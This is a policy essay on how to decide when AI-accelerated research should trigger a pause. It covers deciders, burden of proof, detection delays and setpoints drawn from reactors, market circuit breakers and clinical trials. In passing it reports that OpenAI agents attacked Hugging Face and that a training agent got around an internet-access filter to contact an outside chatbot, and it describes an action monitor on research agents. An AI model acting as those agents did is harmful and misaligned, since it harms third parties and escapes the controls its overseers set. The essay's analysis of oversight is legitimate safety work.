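METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic have changed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes after seeing the company's comments. For the November reviews, Anthropic could still redact material, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions.

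A right to disclose redactions is an improvement, since readers at least know what they are missing, but it does not give them the data they need to judge whether the threshold has been met. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's assessment "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the threshold has been crossed, also wants far more concrete evidence.

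Anthropic argues that rivals could profit from the details and use them to go faster. That justifies keeping some evidence from the public, but not from whoever decides whether the threshold has been met, and it doesn't justify letting the company choose what to remove. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report, but a permanent rule would be better. The decider would see everything. The developer could ask for secrecy only for the evidence, and could never redact the measured speed-up, its margin of error or the auditor's opinion on whether the threshold had been crossed. Under this rule, the public would have seen the 1.97 figure in August.

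### Clauses that depend on rivals

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival, and find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from dropping its safeguards altogether. But if every company had the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Suppose four developers' safeguards scored 9, 8, 7 and 2 on some scale. Each of the first three could weaken its safeguards to just above 2. The condition about overall risk might stop them, but each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition.

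Anthropic has no identical clause but takes a similar position. Tom's Hardware reports that the company would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the October prospectus the same way, saying that embedded evaluators are the only part of "pacing the frontier" that Anthropic would adopt alone. The delay Anthropic described in November went somewhat further than that.

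The commercial argument for this flexibility is strong, but it supports a shared trigger more than an escape clause. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a "very substantial" delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that stopped alone could lose its position within one pause, and a less careful developer might take the lead. But if each company can release itself, suspecting a rival of breaking the rules is enough to end the pause. A developer whose rival breaks the rules should instead be able to ask the regulator for relief, and should keep its safeguards in place until it gets an answer.

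### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Low, since a pause costs it money | Immediate, if it wants to decide |
| An embedded evaluator | Wide, but currently at the company's discretion | Moderate, since the company can end the access | Days or weeks |
| A regulator | As wide as the law allows | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Weeks or months without staff on site |
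| A panel with a default rule | Depends on who supplies its evidence | High, if members have fixed terms and no stake | Set by a deadline |

A company knows its own research best, and only the company can act on a forecast of models that do not exist yet. But its internal checks are not independent. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer who signs off Anthropic's risk assessments before larger training runs, is one of the company's co-founders. Under the structure set out for the share sale, Amodei and his six co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Observer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks,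 but not for self-improvement.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for long periods. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, and that Altman has pledged the same kind of access at OpenAI. Evaluators already inside can notice a change without spending eleven weeks collecting data. But a company that can withdraw access has some power over what evaluators write, even if it never withdraws it, and evaluators who work beside the staff for years may come to share their assumptions.

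Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the standards of independence for bank examiners, and Amodei himself wants evaluators to work like bank supervisors. A bank can't turn its examiners away or edit their findings, and the examiners must keep the bank's secrets. Evaluators with the same legal powers and duties could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted without passing it to competitors.

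A regulator, unlike an evaluator, can compel disclosure and order a halt. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The danger that officials will refuse to act is at least as great in the United States, where President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An official who answers to him might never declare the threshold met, whatever the evidence.

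A panel with a default rule protects against an official who won't decide. The law would give the panel a deadline, such as seven days after the auditor's reading, and the threshold would count as met if the panel had not ruled by then. The number of votes needed matters a lot. Suppose each of five members judges the evidence correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Votes needed to declare the threshold met | Missed crossings | False declarations |
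|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |

Real members would read the same report and make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel would be less reliable than the table indicates. The table still shows why requiring near-unanimity is dangerous when missing a crossing is worse than declaring one that hasn't happened.

The best arrangement would divide the work. Evaluators embedded in the company, with a legal right of access, would measure the speed-up, and a panel appointed from outside the industry would rule on it by a deadline. A regulator would enforce the ruling but could not block it. The company could declare the threshold met at any time, as Anthropic did, but would have no power to decide that it had not been met.

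### Who has to prove what

The decider also needs a burden of proof, which determines what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it was throughout Anthropic's case. Suppose a pause had depended only on whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. The evidence for July is the private risk report, and for October it is METR's estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Rule | July | October |
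|---|---|---|
| Pause if evaluators show with 95% confidence that the pace has doubled | No pause | No pause |
| Pause if a doubling is more likely than not | No pause | No pause |
| Pause if a doubling is plausible | Pause | Pause |
| Pause unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the pace has not doubled | Pause | Pause |

The October case is close under the second rule. If the errors above 1.9 are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true speed-up exceeded two was about 40%. A pause would then be justified if missing a real doubling did more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.6 ÷ 0.4).

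Because these measurements are so uncertain, the estimate at which a laboratory must pause under a threshold of "twice the baseline" depends on who has the burden of proof. The upper end of METR's interval is about 1.47 times the central estimate, and the lower end is about 0.79 times. If future estimates have the same relative error, a developer that has to prove its speed-up is below two would have to pause once the estimate reached about 1.4 (2 ÷ 1.47). If evaluators had to prove that the speed-up is above two, the developer could continue until the estimate passed about 2.5 (2 ÷ 0.79).

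The choice of rule also affects what a developer wants to reveal. Vague data and redactions protect the developer if evaluators must prove a doubling. If the developer must disprove one, missing evidence counts against it, and better measurement lets it continue for longer. METR would have received a better survey in February if Anthropic had needed one to keep working.

That case also shows a drawback of putting the burden of proof on the developer. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, partly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. A strict rule would have stopped the model anyway until Anthropic improved its argument. Such a rule could hurt small developers more, since they have fewer people to write these arguments. Applying it only to developers with very large research budgets would spare most small ones, and a short first pause would limit the damage to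 the rest.

The burden of proof should therefore fall on the developer once a preliminary sign appears, such as an estimated speed-up of 1.5 or the company's forecast that its pace will double. Until then, evaluators would have to show a reason for concern, so developers would not have to prove from the day they open that no explosion is under way. Anthropic would have had to make its case by September, when, according to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

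A successful defence should also expire, as financial figures already do under US securities rules. According to National Law Review, Anthropic's 30 June accounts would generally have become too old for its share sale after 13 November, when it would have needed newer ones to go ahead. No such rule applied to its finding that AI had not doubled the pace of research. That finding described the company on 15 July and was still its latest full report on the subject in early November. Because the pace of research can double within a year, a finding should lapse after perhaps sixty days, and the threshold should then count as met until the developer supplies a new one.

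## Calculating how late the trigger fires

Even a fresh finding describes the past. By the time anyone can act on it, the laboratory may have been working at the faster pace for months. Latency is the time between the real crossing of a threshold and the moment a halt takes effect. It has six stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | Assumed length |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Faster research has to reach a finished model | 3 months |
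| Testing | Someone has to score the model | 2 weeks |
| Detection | Enough scores have to accumulate to rule out noise | 6 months |
| Review | Outsiders have to check the finding | 10 weeks |
| Decision | Someone has to declare the threshold met | 2 weeks |
| Halt | The work has to stop | 2 weeks |

The stages add up to about thirteen months. Their lengths are rough assumptions for a laboratory whose pace doubles while no outside evaluator is on site. In practice the stages can overlap, because reviewers can start work before the trend is clear.

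### Evidence for the shorter stages

The three months for research are based on the length of a large training run, but some improvements arrive sooner. According to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic's unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 came only a month or two apart.

A company can score its own model soon after training, but outsiders wait much longer. Model 2 was ready in July, but the public did not learn until 5 November how much the unreleased models had steepened Anthropic's trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even METR lacked unrestricted access to those models. Testing may also become slower, because evaluators have to replace a saturated test before they can measure the next model's gain. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that research-related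 abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

METR's publication dates suggest that review takes two to three months:

- METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, at least ten weeks after the report.
- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window closed on 16 March, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the report to 19 May, nine weeks later.
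- Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of the August risk report relatively lightweight, since they used only the report itself. It still appeared fourteen weeks after 15 July, the date that the report describes.
- METR's "brief" investigation of the Hugging Face breach came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

An unprepared review would take longer. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Rodriguez points out that faster progress also leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic probably finished two more models during METR's eleven weeks there.

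The decision can be quick if the decision-maker wants to make it. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after METR published, and eight days after telling investors that this might happen soon. Its internal discussion may have begun much earlier, so the decision took at least five days.

### Telling a doubling from noise

Detection is the longest stage because a model's score can be above or below the trend by chance. Suppose an auditor knows that the baseline is 15 index points a year. The true pace then rises to 30. The laboratory finishes one model every three months, and the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The auditor fits a line to the scores, starting with the last model on the old trend. The standard error of the line's slope, meaning the typical error that noise causes, is

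SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the noise in each score, tᵢ is the time in years at which each model appeared, and t̄ is the average of those times.

After six months, the auditor has models from 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years. Their squared distances from the average time add up to 0.125, so the standard error is 2 ÷ √0.125, or 5.7 points a year. The slope exceeds the baseline by 15 points a year, which is about 2.7 standard errors.

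| Months since the change | Models | Standard error (points a year) | Excess slope in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 6 | 3 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 84% |
| 9 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 99% |

The last column is for an auditor who reports a speed-up whenever the slope exceeds the baseline by more than 1.64 standard errors. When the pace is constant, this rule gives a false alarm in 5% of readings.

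Six months is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it is only long enough to show that the pace has risen. Telling a doubling from a 1.5-fold speed-up takes longer, because the two slopes differ by only 7.5 points a year. That difference is 1.3 standard errors after six months, 2.1 after nine and 3.0 after twelve. A fivefold pace would exceed the baseline by 5.3 standard errors after three months, so noise is a weak reason to wait longer than that under OpenAI's fivefold condition.

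The assumed noise is realistic for a public index. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Real differences between models add to the scatter. If the total noise were 4 points, the excess slope after nine months would be only 2.1 standard errors.

Extra models help less than extra time. If the laboratory finished a model every six weeks, the excess after six months would rise only from 2.7 to 3.0 standard errors. An auditor could not enforce one of the restrictions that Ord lists, a speed limit on the increase in capability per month, because the noise is too large over such a short period. Doubling the pace adds only 1.25 points to the normal gain in a month, while the difference between two scores has a noise of 2.8 points (2 × √2).

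If the auditor also used the level that the old trend predicts for each new model, the excess would reach 4.2 standard errors after six months instead of nine. But this test cannot distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace. A pace that keeps rising is easier to detect. If the speed-up started at a factor of two and doubled every six months, the ordinary slope test would show an excess of 5.0 standard errors after six months.

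Analysts have also disagreed about past changes. Using scores up to at least November 2025, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but none on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The difference might be real, since recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. A short series that shows no acceleration is therefore weak evidence of a steady pace.

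### How much progress the delay allows

At a constant speed-up of s, a delay of L years brings s × L years of baseline progress. If the speed-up also doubles every d years, it reaches s × 2^(t/d) after t years. Adding up progress from the start of the delay to its end gives

progress = (s × d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With s = 2 and d = 0.5, the first bracket is 1.44. For a delay of six months, 2^(L/d) is 2, so the second bracket is 1 and the laboratory makes 1.4 years of baseline progress.

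| Delay | Constant 2x | 2x, doubling every year | 2x, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Nobody knows which column is right. The speed-up could also fade, in which case even the first column's figures would be too high. The three assumptions give similar results over short delays, but over the full thirteen months they give 2.2, 3.2 and 5.0 years of progress. In the fastest case, the laboratory would by then be progressing at nine times the baseline pace, so each further month of delay would bring nine months of baseline progress. Saving a month at any stage removes a month from the end of the delay, when progress is fastest.

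Anthropic's case gives a real example. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed its threshold by 15 July, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. Those 118 days consist of:

- 28 days before METR began work at Anthropic;
- 78 days of METR's work there;
- 7 days until METR published;
- 5 days until Anthropic's declaration.

At a constant 2x speed-up, four months give about eight months of baseline progress. Across the range of 1.3x to 3x that METR would not find surprising, they give between five and twelve months. If the speed-up had started at 2x in July and doubled every six months, they would give almost ten months.

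The real delay may have been shorter, since a crossing by 15 July was plausible but not certain. It may also have been longer, since 15 July is only the date the risk report covers and the crossing could have come earlier. The delay also continued after the declaration, because declaring the crossing did not by itself stop anything.

### How fast companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work between July and September. They were responding to security incidents rather than to a measured speed-up, but their pauses give some idea of how long stopping takes.

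OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised that they were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Altman said the breach forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

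The September pause gives a better estimate of stopping time. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On this account, OpenAI took no more than five days to decide on and announce the wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, which would mean the decision took much longer.

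None of these pauses stopped all research. The two-week pause in August covered one kind of training, so pretraining and experiments could continue. The September pause applied to OpenAI's most capable models when they used tools, so staff could keep working with weaker ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped training in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments. The company still finished training Models 3 and 4 by October. Pauses like these can reduce a particular danger without interrupting the feedback loop.

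A company could probably stop its research agents in less time than it takes to decide to stop them. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A system that can block individual actions could presumably block all of them, at least on the platforms it covers. Such a halt need not stop safety research, which used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

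A halt across several companies would take longer, because it is complete only when the slowest has stopped. If each of five companies had an 80% chance of stopping within a week, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each company waited a week for proof that the one before it had stopped, the fifth would stop four weeks after the first. A common date would avoid that wait, but inspectors would still need time to check every company. A shared halt would also have to cover the same work everywhere, including at companies that opposed it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to pause and when to resume in 2026.

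### Shortening the delay

Continuous reporting is the safest way to save time. Anthropic plans to publish its research metrics regularly, and an evaluator who received such data every month could begin checking before anyone suspected a crossing. If this reduced review from ten weeks to two, the total delay would fall from thirteen months to about eleven. In the fastest case above, that would mean 3.7 years of progress during the delay instead of 5.0.

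However, more frequent readings can add false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a year is 19% with four independent readings and 46% with twelve. Successive readings share much of their data, so the real increase would be smaller. The auditor could collect data every month but test for a speed-up only once a quarter, or demand stronger evidence at each monthly reading.

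A forecast-based trigger saves more time because it fires on the speed-up that a company or outside forecaster expects, as Anthropic's threshold did in November. Forecasters can use evidence available before a model is finished, such as results from small experiments or early scores from a training run. If good forecasts replaced the six-month detection stage, the delay would fall to seven months. Progress during the delay would fall from 5.0 years to 1.8 in the fastest case, and from 2.2 years to 1.2 at a constant 2x.

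But forecasts of AI progress are unstable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030. After METR's report, his median date was 2027, according to thezvi. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one that appeared about a 4% chance. If a law had required a pause once Lifland's median was less than two years away, that one report would have triggered it, even though Anthropic's pace had not changed when METR published the report.

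Lifland had good reason to revise his forecast, because METR had seen data he had not. His revision shows that a forecast-based trigger depends on when forecasters get information, which is another argument for continuous reporting. thezvi thinks forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed, but also worries that some are now overreacting. A trigger based on outside forecasts alone could therefore have fired too late in 2026 and could fire too early in 2027.

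Companies have better information but a reason to forecast low. A regulator could require them to register forecasts of their own speed-up, and could then compare these with later measurements. If a company had forecast 1.5 and later measured 1.8, the regulator could multiply the company's next forecast by 1.2 before comparing it with the threshold. This correction would be crude after one or two forecasts, but it would remove some of the benefit of forecasting low.

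A provisional pause can start earlier because it requires weaker evidence. With the detection figures above, an auditor who wanted an 84% chance of catching a doubling after three months instead of six would have to report any slope more than 0.3 standard errors above the baseline. False alarms would rise from 5% to 37% of readings. With four readings a year, a laboratory progressing at a steady pace would have about one and a half false alarms annually, and would lose about three weeks if each led to a two-week pause.

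In return, the trigger would usually fire three months sooner. That prevents six months of baseline progress at a constant 2x, and almost two years in the fastest case. This is worthwhile only if two weeks are enough to find out whether the alarm was real, but a pause in training stops the supply of new models whose scores would show that. The auditor would have to examine other evidence, such as spending on research agents, and test existing models more thoroughly, which reduces measurement error but not real differences between models.

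Forecasts and three-month readings therefore justify a short, provisional pause but not a long one. During the short pause, the company should stop its largest training runs and the agents working on them, while evaluators keep access to the finished models. It could resume after two weeks unless the evaluators found further evidence of a speed-up.

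## Setting the threshold with a safety margin

AI progress can keep accelerating until a halt takes effect, so a trigger has to be set at a lower speed-up than the one its drafter wants to prevent. Engineers use the term "setpoint" for the measured value at which a protective system acts. Nuclear regulators, stock exchanges and medical researchers have chosen such values for decades, and their successes and some of their failures can help in choosing one for AI.

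### From safety limit to reactor setpoint

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when a quantity such as temperature or pressure reaches a preset value, called the setpoint. US rules require a setpoint that lets the automatic action correct the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). The guide endorses a standard that the International Society of Automation reaffirmed in 2025.

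The reactor designer NuScale explains its method in NuScale Power's *Submittal of Changes to “NuScale Instrument Setpoint Methodology Technical Report”* (2017). Engineers work downwards from the danger:

1. The safety limit is the value that the reactor must never exceed.
2. The analytical limit is lower. Engineers simulate accidents to find the latest point at which protective action can start and still keep the reactor within the safety limit. This gap covers the response time, because the temperature keeps rising while the signal travels and the control rods drop.
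3. The limiting trip setpoint is the analytical limit minus the instrument's total error, including its drift between calibrations.
4. The nominal trip setpoint includes some extra margin, and this is the value at which the reactor actually trips.

NuScale illustrates the third step with a hypothetical instrument, giving each error as a percentage of the measuring range. Three independent random errors are 1% each. Two others, of 1.5% and 2%, affect each other, so they count as a single error of 3.5%. The combined random error is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 3.5²), or 3.9%. Errors that may always push the reading the same way count in full, and here they could make it 6.5% too low. Adding this to the random error gives a total of 10.4%, which is less than the 13% from adding every error in full because independent errors rarely all push the reading the same way.

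NuScale's analytical limit for its hottest coolant is 610 °F, and the instrument that measures it has a range of 250 °F. If the instrument's error were 10.4% of that range, it could read 26 °F too low, so the reactor would have to trip at 584 °F. NuScale gave its preliminary error estimates to the NRC but redacted them from the public version. The same arrangement would let an AI developer share secrets with a regulator without making them public.

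The safety margin needs a separate allowance for drift. Suppose a sensor drifts by up to 0.25% every six months and technicians recalibrate it every two years. The allowance is 1% if the drift always goes in the same direction, but only 0.5% if each period's drift is independent. An AI benchmark that models have nearly mastered drifts in one direction because it increasingly understates their progress, so a drafter should use the larger allowance.

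Setpoints most often drift out of compliance because they have too little margin, according to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). Some operators had set theirs equal to the limit. NuScale Power attributes part of the problem to operators wanting as much room as possible to run the reactor, an incentive that AI developers share.

### Two sensors out of four

A single faulty sensor could shut down a healthy reactor or fail to stop a dangerous one. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes a design in which four sensors measure each quantity and the reactor shuts down if any two reach the setpoint. With two sensors, either of which can shut down the reactor, one fault causes an unnecessary shutdown. Using three sensors and requiring two votes prevents this, but technicians test a sensor by putting it in the tripped state, which counts as one vote,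 so either of the other two can then cause a shutdown. With four sensors, technicians can bypass the one being tested and still require two votes from the remaining three.

The same rule could combine the findings of four evaluation teams. If each team missed 10% of real crossings and raised a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others, a two-out-of-four rule would miss 0.4% of crossings and raise false alarms 5% of the time. For their errors to be independent, each team would need its own tests.

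Two other features of the design are worth copying. A loss of power trips the reactor, so a protection system that has lost power isn't mistaken for one reporting safe conditions. A missing report from an AI developer should likewise count as a reading above the setpoint. Reactors also trip when power is high or rising fast, which supports using both kinds of AI trigger. One of NuScale's protective functions resembles a speed-up, since it divides the current neutron count by a baseline count. Its analytical limit is 3.2, and reaching the setpoint shuts off a water supply, which is milder than tripping the reactor.

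### Stock-market halts

US exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each cause a 15-minute halt, unless they come after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges adopted the first version of this circuit breaker in 1988, and it halted trading only once before 2020.

The circuit breaker then halted trading four times in ten days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the index had fallen 7% by 9:34 a.m. on 9 March, 9:35 a.m. on 12 March, 9:30:01 a.m. on 16 March (one second after trading opened) and 12:56 p.m. on 18 March. No fall reached 13%, although the market closed 12% down on 16 March. The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market.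 Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were judging their own system.

Even this well-rehearsed halt did not take effect everywhere at once. Staff at CME, the main futures exchange, halted trading manually about a minute after each trigger, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The exchanges test their share-trading halts four times a year. AI developers should rehearse a pause too, because a first attempt during an emergency would probably go worse.

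China's stock market circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016, failed within days. It halted trading for 15 minutes after the index moved 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index fell 5% at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, and the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index fell 5% at 9:42 a.m., and trading resumed for only about a minute before the 7% halt. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

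Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together. The regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, but accepted that it had done more harm than good. The regulator also said that it had amplified volatility, in a statement reported by BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

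### The magnet effect

If traders hurry to sell because they fear being unable to sell during a trading halt, they can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and they disagree about how strong it is.

Jian and colleagues found some evidence of it in Chinese index futures. As the market neared a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, though volatility and the chance of a further fall changed little. They found no such pattern in a control period without a circuit breaker, even though the index moved far enough in that period to have triggered one. This comparison is helpful, but the circuit breaker was in force on only four days.

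The finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors found a similar effect in US futures data from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached the threshold, which matches their model. However, markets that have already fallen far are volatile for other reasons too.

The exchanges' industry association, WFE, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020, which is evidence against the effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices seemed to fall faster towards the threshold that month. But it also cites the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days with halts, the market then stayed near the 7% level for most of the session.

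A magnet effect is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is probably worst when ordinary fluctuations can reach the threshold. For this reason, Chen would set thresholds further out in more volatile markets and look for direct signs of market malfunction, rather than rely only on the size of the fall.

An AI laboratory close to its threshold would also have reasons to hurry. If it expected that in a month it would lose the right to train models, it could start its largest training run at once, run as many research agents as its chips allowed, and cut its safety tests short to release a model before the halt. Under a shared trigger, its rivals would do the same, because the halt would freeze their relative positions. The extra work could raise the measured pace and trigger the halt sooner.

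Unlike most traders, a laboratory has a lot of control over the number that triggers the pause. It could delay scoring a new model to stay just below the threshold. A fixed testing schedule would prevent that. If the pause also covered training runs already under way, laboratories would have much less reason to start runs early.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers want to end a trial early if a treatment clearly works or clearly harms patients. But each extra check of the data adds another chance of a false alarm, as it does for an AI auditor. If researchers test the accumulating results at the usual 5% level each time, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 13% with four checks and 19% with ten.

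They therefore fix a stopping boundary before the trial begins. Pocock's boundary requires equally strong evidence at every look at the data. With five looks, a result crosses it only if one at least as strong would arise by chance less than about 1.6% of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts extremely strict and then relaxes, with that threshold rising from about 0.0005% at the first of five looks to 4% at the last.

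Pocock's approach suits an AI trigger better because early detection matters most for such a trigger. The auditor in the earlier example reported a speed-up at 1.64 standard errors. With four quarterly readings, the auditor would need to raise that threshold to about 2.2 standard errors to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%. The chance of detecting a doubled pace at the six-month reading would then fall from 84% to about two-thirds.

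In a clinical trial, an independent monitoring board usually examines the interim results, while the company and the doctors running the trial don't see how the treatment groups compare. This keeps them from adjusting the trial to suit the trend. An AI developer can't be kept from seeing its models' scores, since it produces them and needs them for its research. Monitoring boards also commonly require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. By the same reasoning, starting an AI pause should require less evidence than ending one.

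Trials that stop early because they measured a large effect tend to overstate it, since chance helps push the result past the stopping boundary. The measured speed-up that triggers a pause will often be an overestimate for the same reason, so a somewhat lower figure on remeasurement would be normal and would not prove that the alarm was false.

### A setpoint for an AI speed-up

Suppose that progress must not pass three times the baseline rate before a halt takes effect, which is the speed that Forethought considers very dangerous. Suppose also that the speed-up doubles every six months, that a halt takes effect three months after the crossing, and that the true speed-up may be 1.47 times the estimate, as at the upper end of METR's confidence interval. The steps are the same as for a reactor, except that the margins divide instead of subtracting:

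- The safety limit is 3x.
- The speed-up grows by a factor of 2^(3/6), or 1.41, during the delay. The analytical limit is 3 ÷ 1.41, or 2.12x.
- The limiting setpoint allows for measurement error and is 2.12 ÷ 1.47, or 1.44x.
- Rounding down gives a nominal setpoint of 1.4x.

In general,

setpoint = limit ÷ (2^(delay ÷ doubling time) × error factor)

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Setpoint |
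|---|---|
| None | 1.44 |
| Limit of 2x | 0.96 |
| Limit of 5x | 2.41 |
| Speed-up doubles every 3 months | 1.02 |
| Speed-up doubles every 12 months | 1.72 |
| Delay of 1 month | 1.82 |
| Delay of 6 months | 1.02 |
| Delay of 13 months | 0.45 |
| Error factor of 1.2 | 1.77 |
| Error factor of 2 | 1.06 |

A trigger with a setpoint below 1 can't work, because a laboratory would have to stop before AI had sped it up at all. The thirteen-month delay estimated earlier for a laboratory with no evaluator on site gives a setpoint below 1. The six-month row shows how exempting training runs already under way could lengthen the delay, since a three-month run that started just before the halt would double it from three months to six.

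The 2x limit also matters because Forethought's 3x refers to software progress alone. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, that corresponds to a doubling of overall progress, which is closer to what METR measured. With a 2x limit, no setpoint would be low enough without a shorter delay or better measurement.

Forethought would pause at 2x, which leaves a safety margin of a factor of 1.5. A measurement error of a factor of 1.47 would use up almost all of it. If the speed-up doubled every six months, the remaining margin would cover a delay of about five days. Forethought also wants laboratories to measure their progress every two months. Adding those two months to the three-month delay would lower the setpoint to 1.15x.

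The calculation assumes that the estimate describes the present pace, but an auditor measures an average over a past period. If the speed-up has risen steadily from 1x to 2x over six months, its average is 1.44x. The trigger would fire at its setpoint, but the laboratory would already be working at 2x. Three months later the speed-up would be 2.8x, or 4.2x with the full measurement error. An auditor should therefore estimate the latest pace from the trend or set the threshold even lower.

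With these inputs, a 1.4x trigger would already have fired in 2026. Anthropic estimated its own speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and METR's later estimate was 1.9. Anyone who thinks Anthropic should not have paused has to reject at least one of the inputs. The assumed doubling every six months is the easiest to reject, because nobody has yet measured how fast the speed-up is growing.

Shortening the delay from three months to one would alone raise the setpoint from 1.44 to 1.82, and reducing the error factor to 1.2 would alone raise it to 1.77. Doing both would raise it to 2.2. Developers who want to go faster therefore have a reason to welcome inspectors and better tests.

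### The cost of false alarms

Measurement error would cause few false alarms at a laboratory that AI had not sped up. If estimates scatter upwards as much as the lower end of METR's interval implies, about 0.3% of readings at that laboratory would reach 1.4x, compared with about 10% at a laboratory running at a steady 1.2x and about 70% at one running at a steady 1.5x. Because their speed-ups are not growing, none of these laboratories would reach 3x. Most false alarms would therefore come from wrongly assuming that the speed-up will keep growing, so evaluators should spend the pause checking that assumption.

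The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how harmful an unnecessary pause is compared with missing a real explosion. If missing one were fifty times as harmful, a pause would be worthwhile once the probability of an explosion passed about 2% (1 ÷ 51). Estimating the ratio of these harms is a judgement about values as much as about evidence, and nobody can calculate it from benchmark scores.

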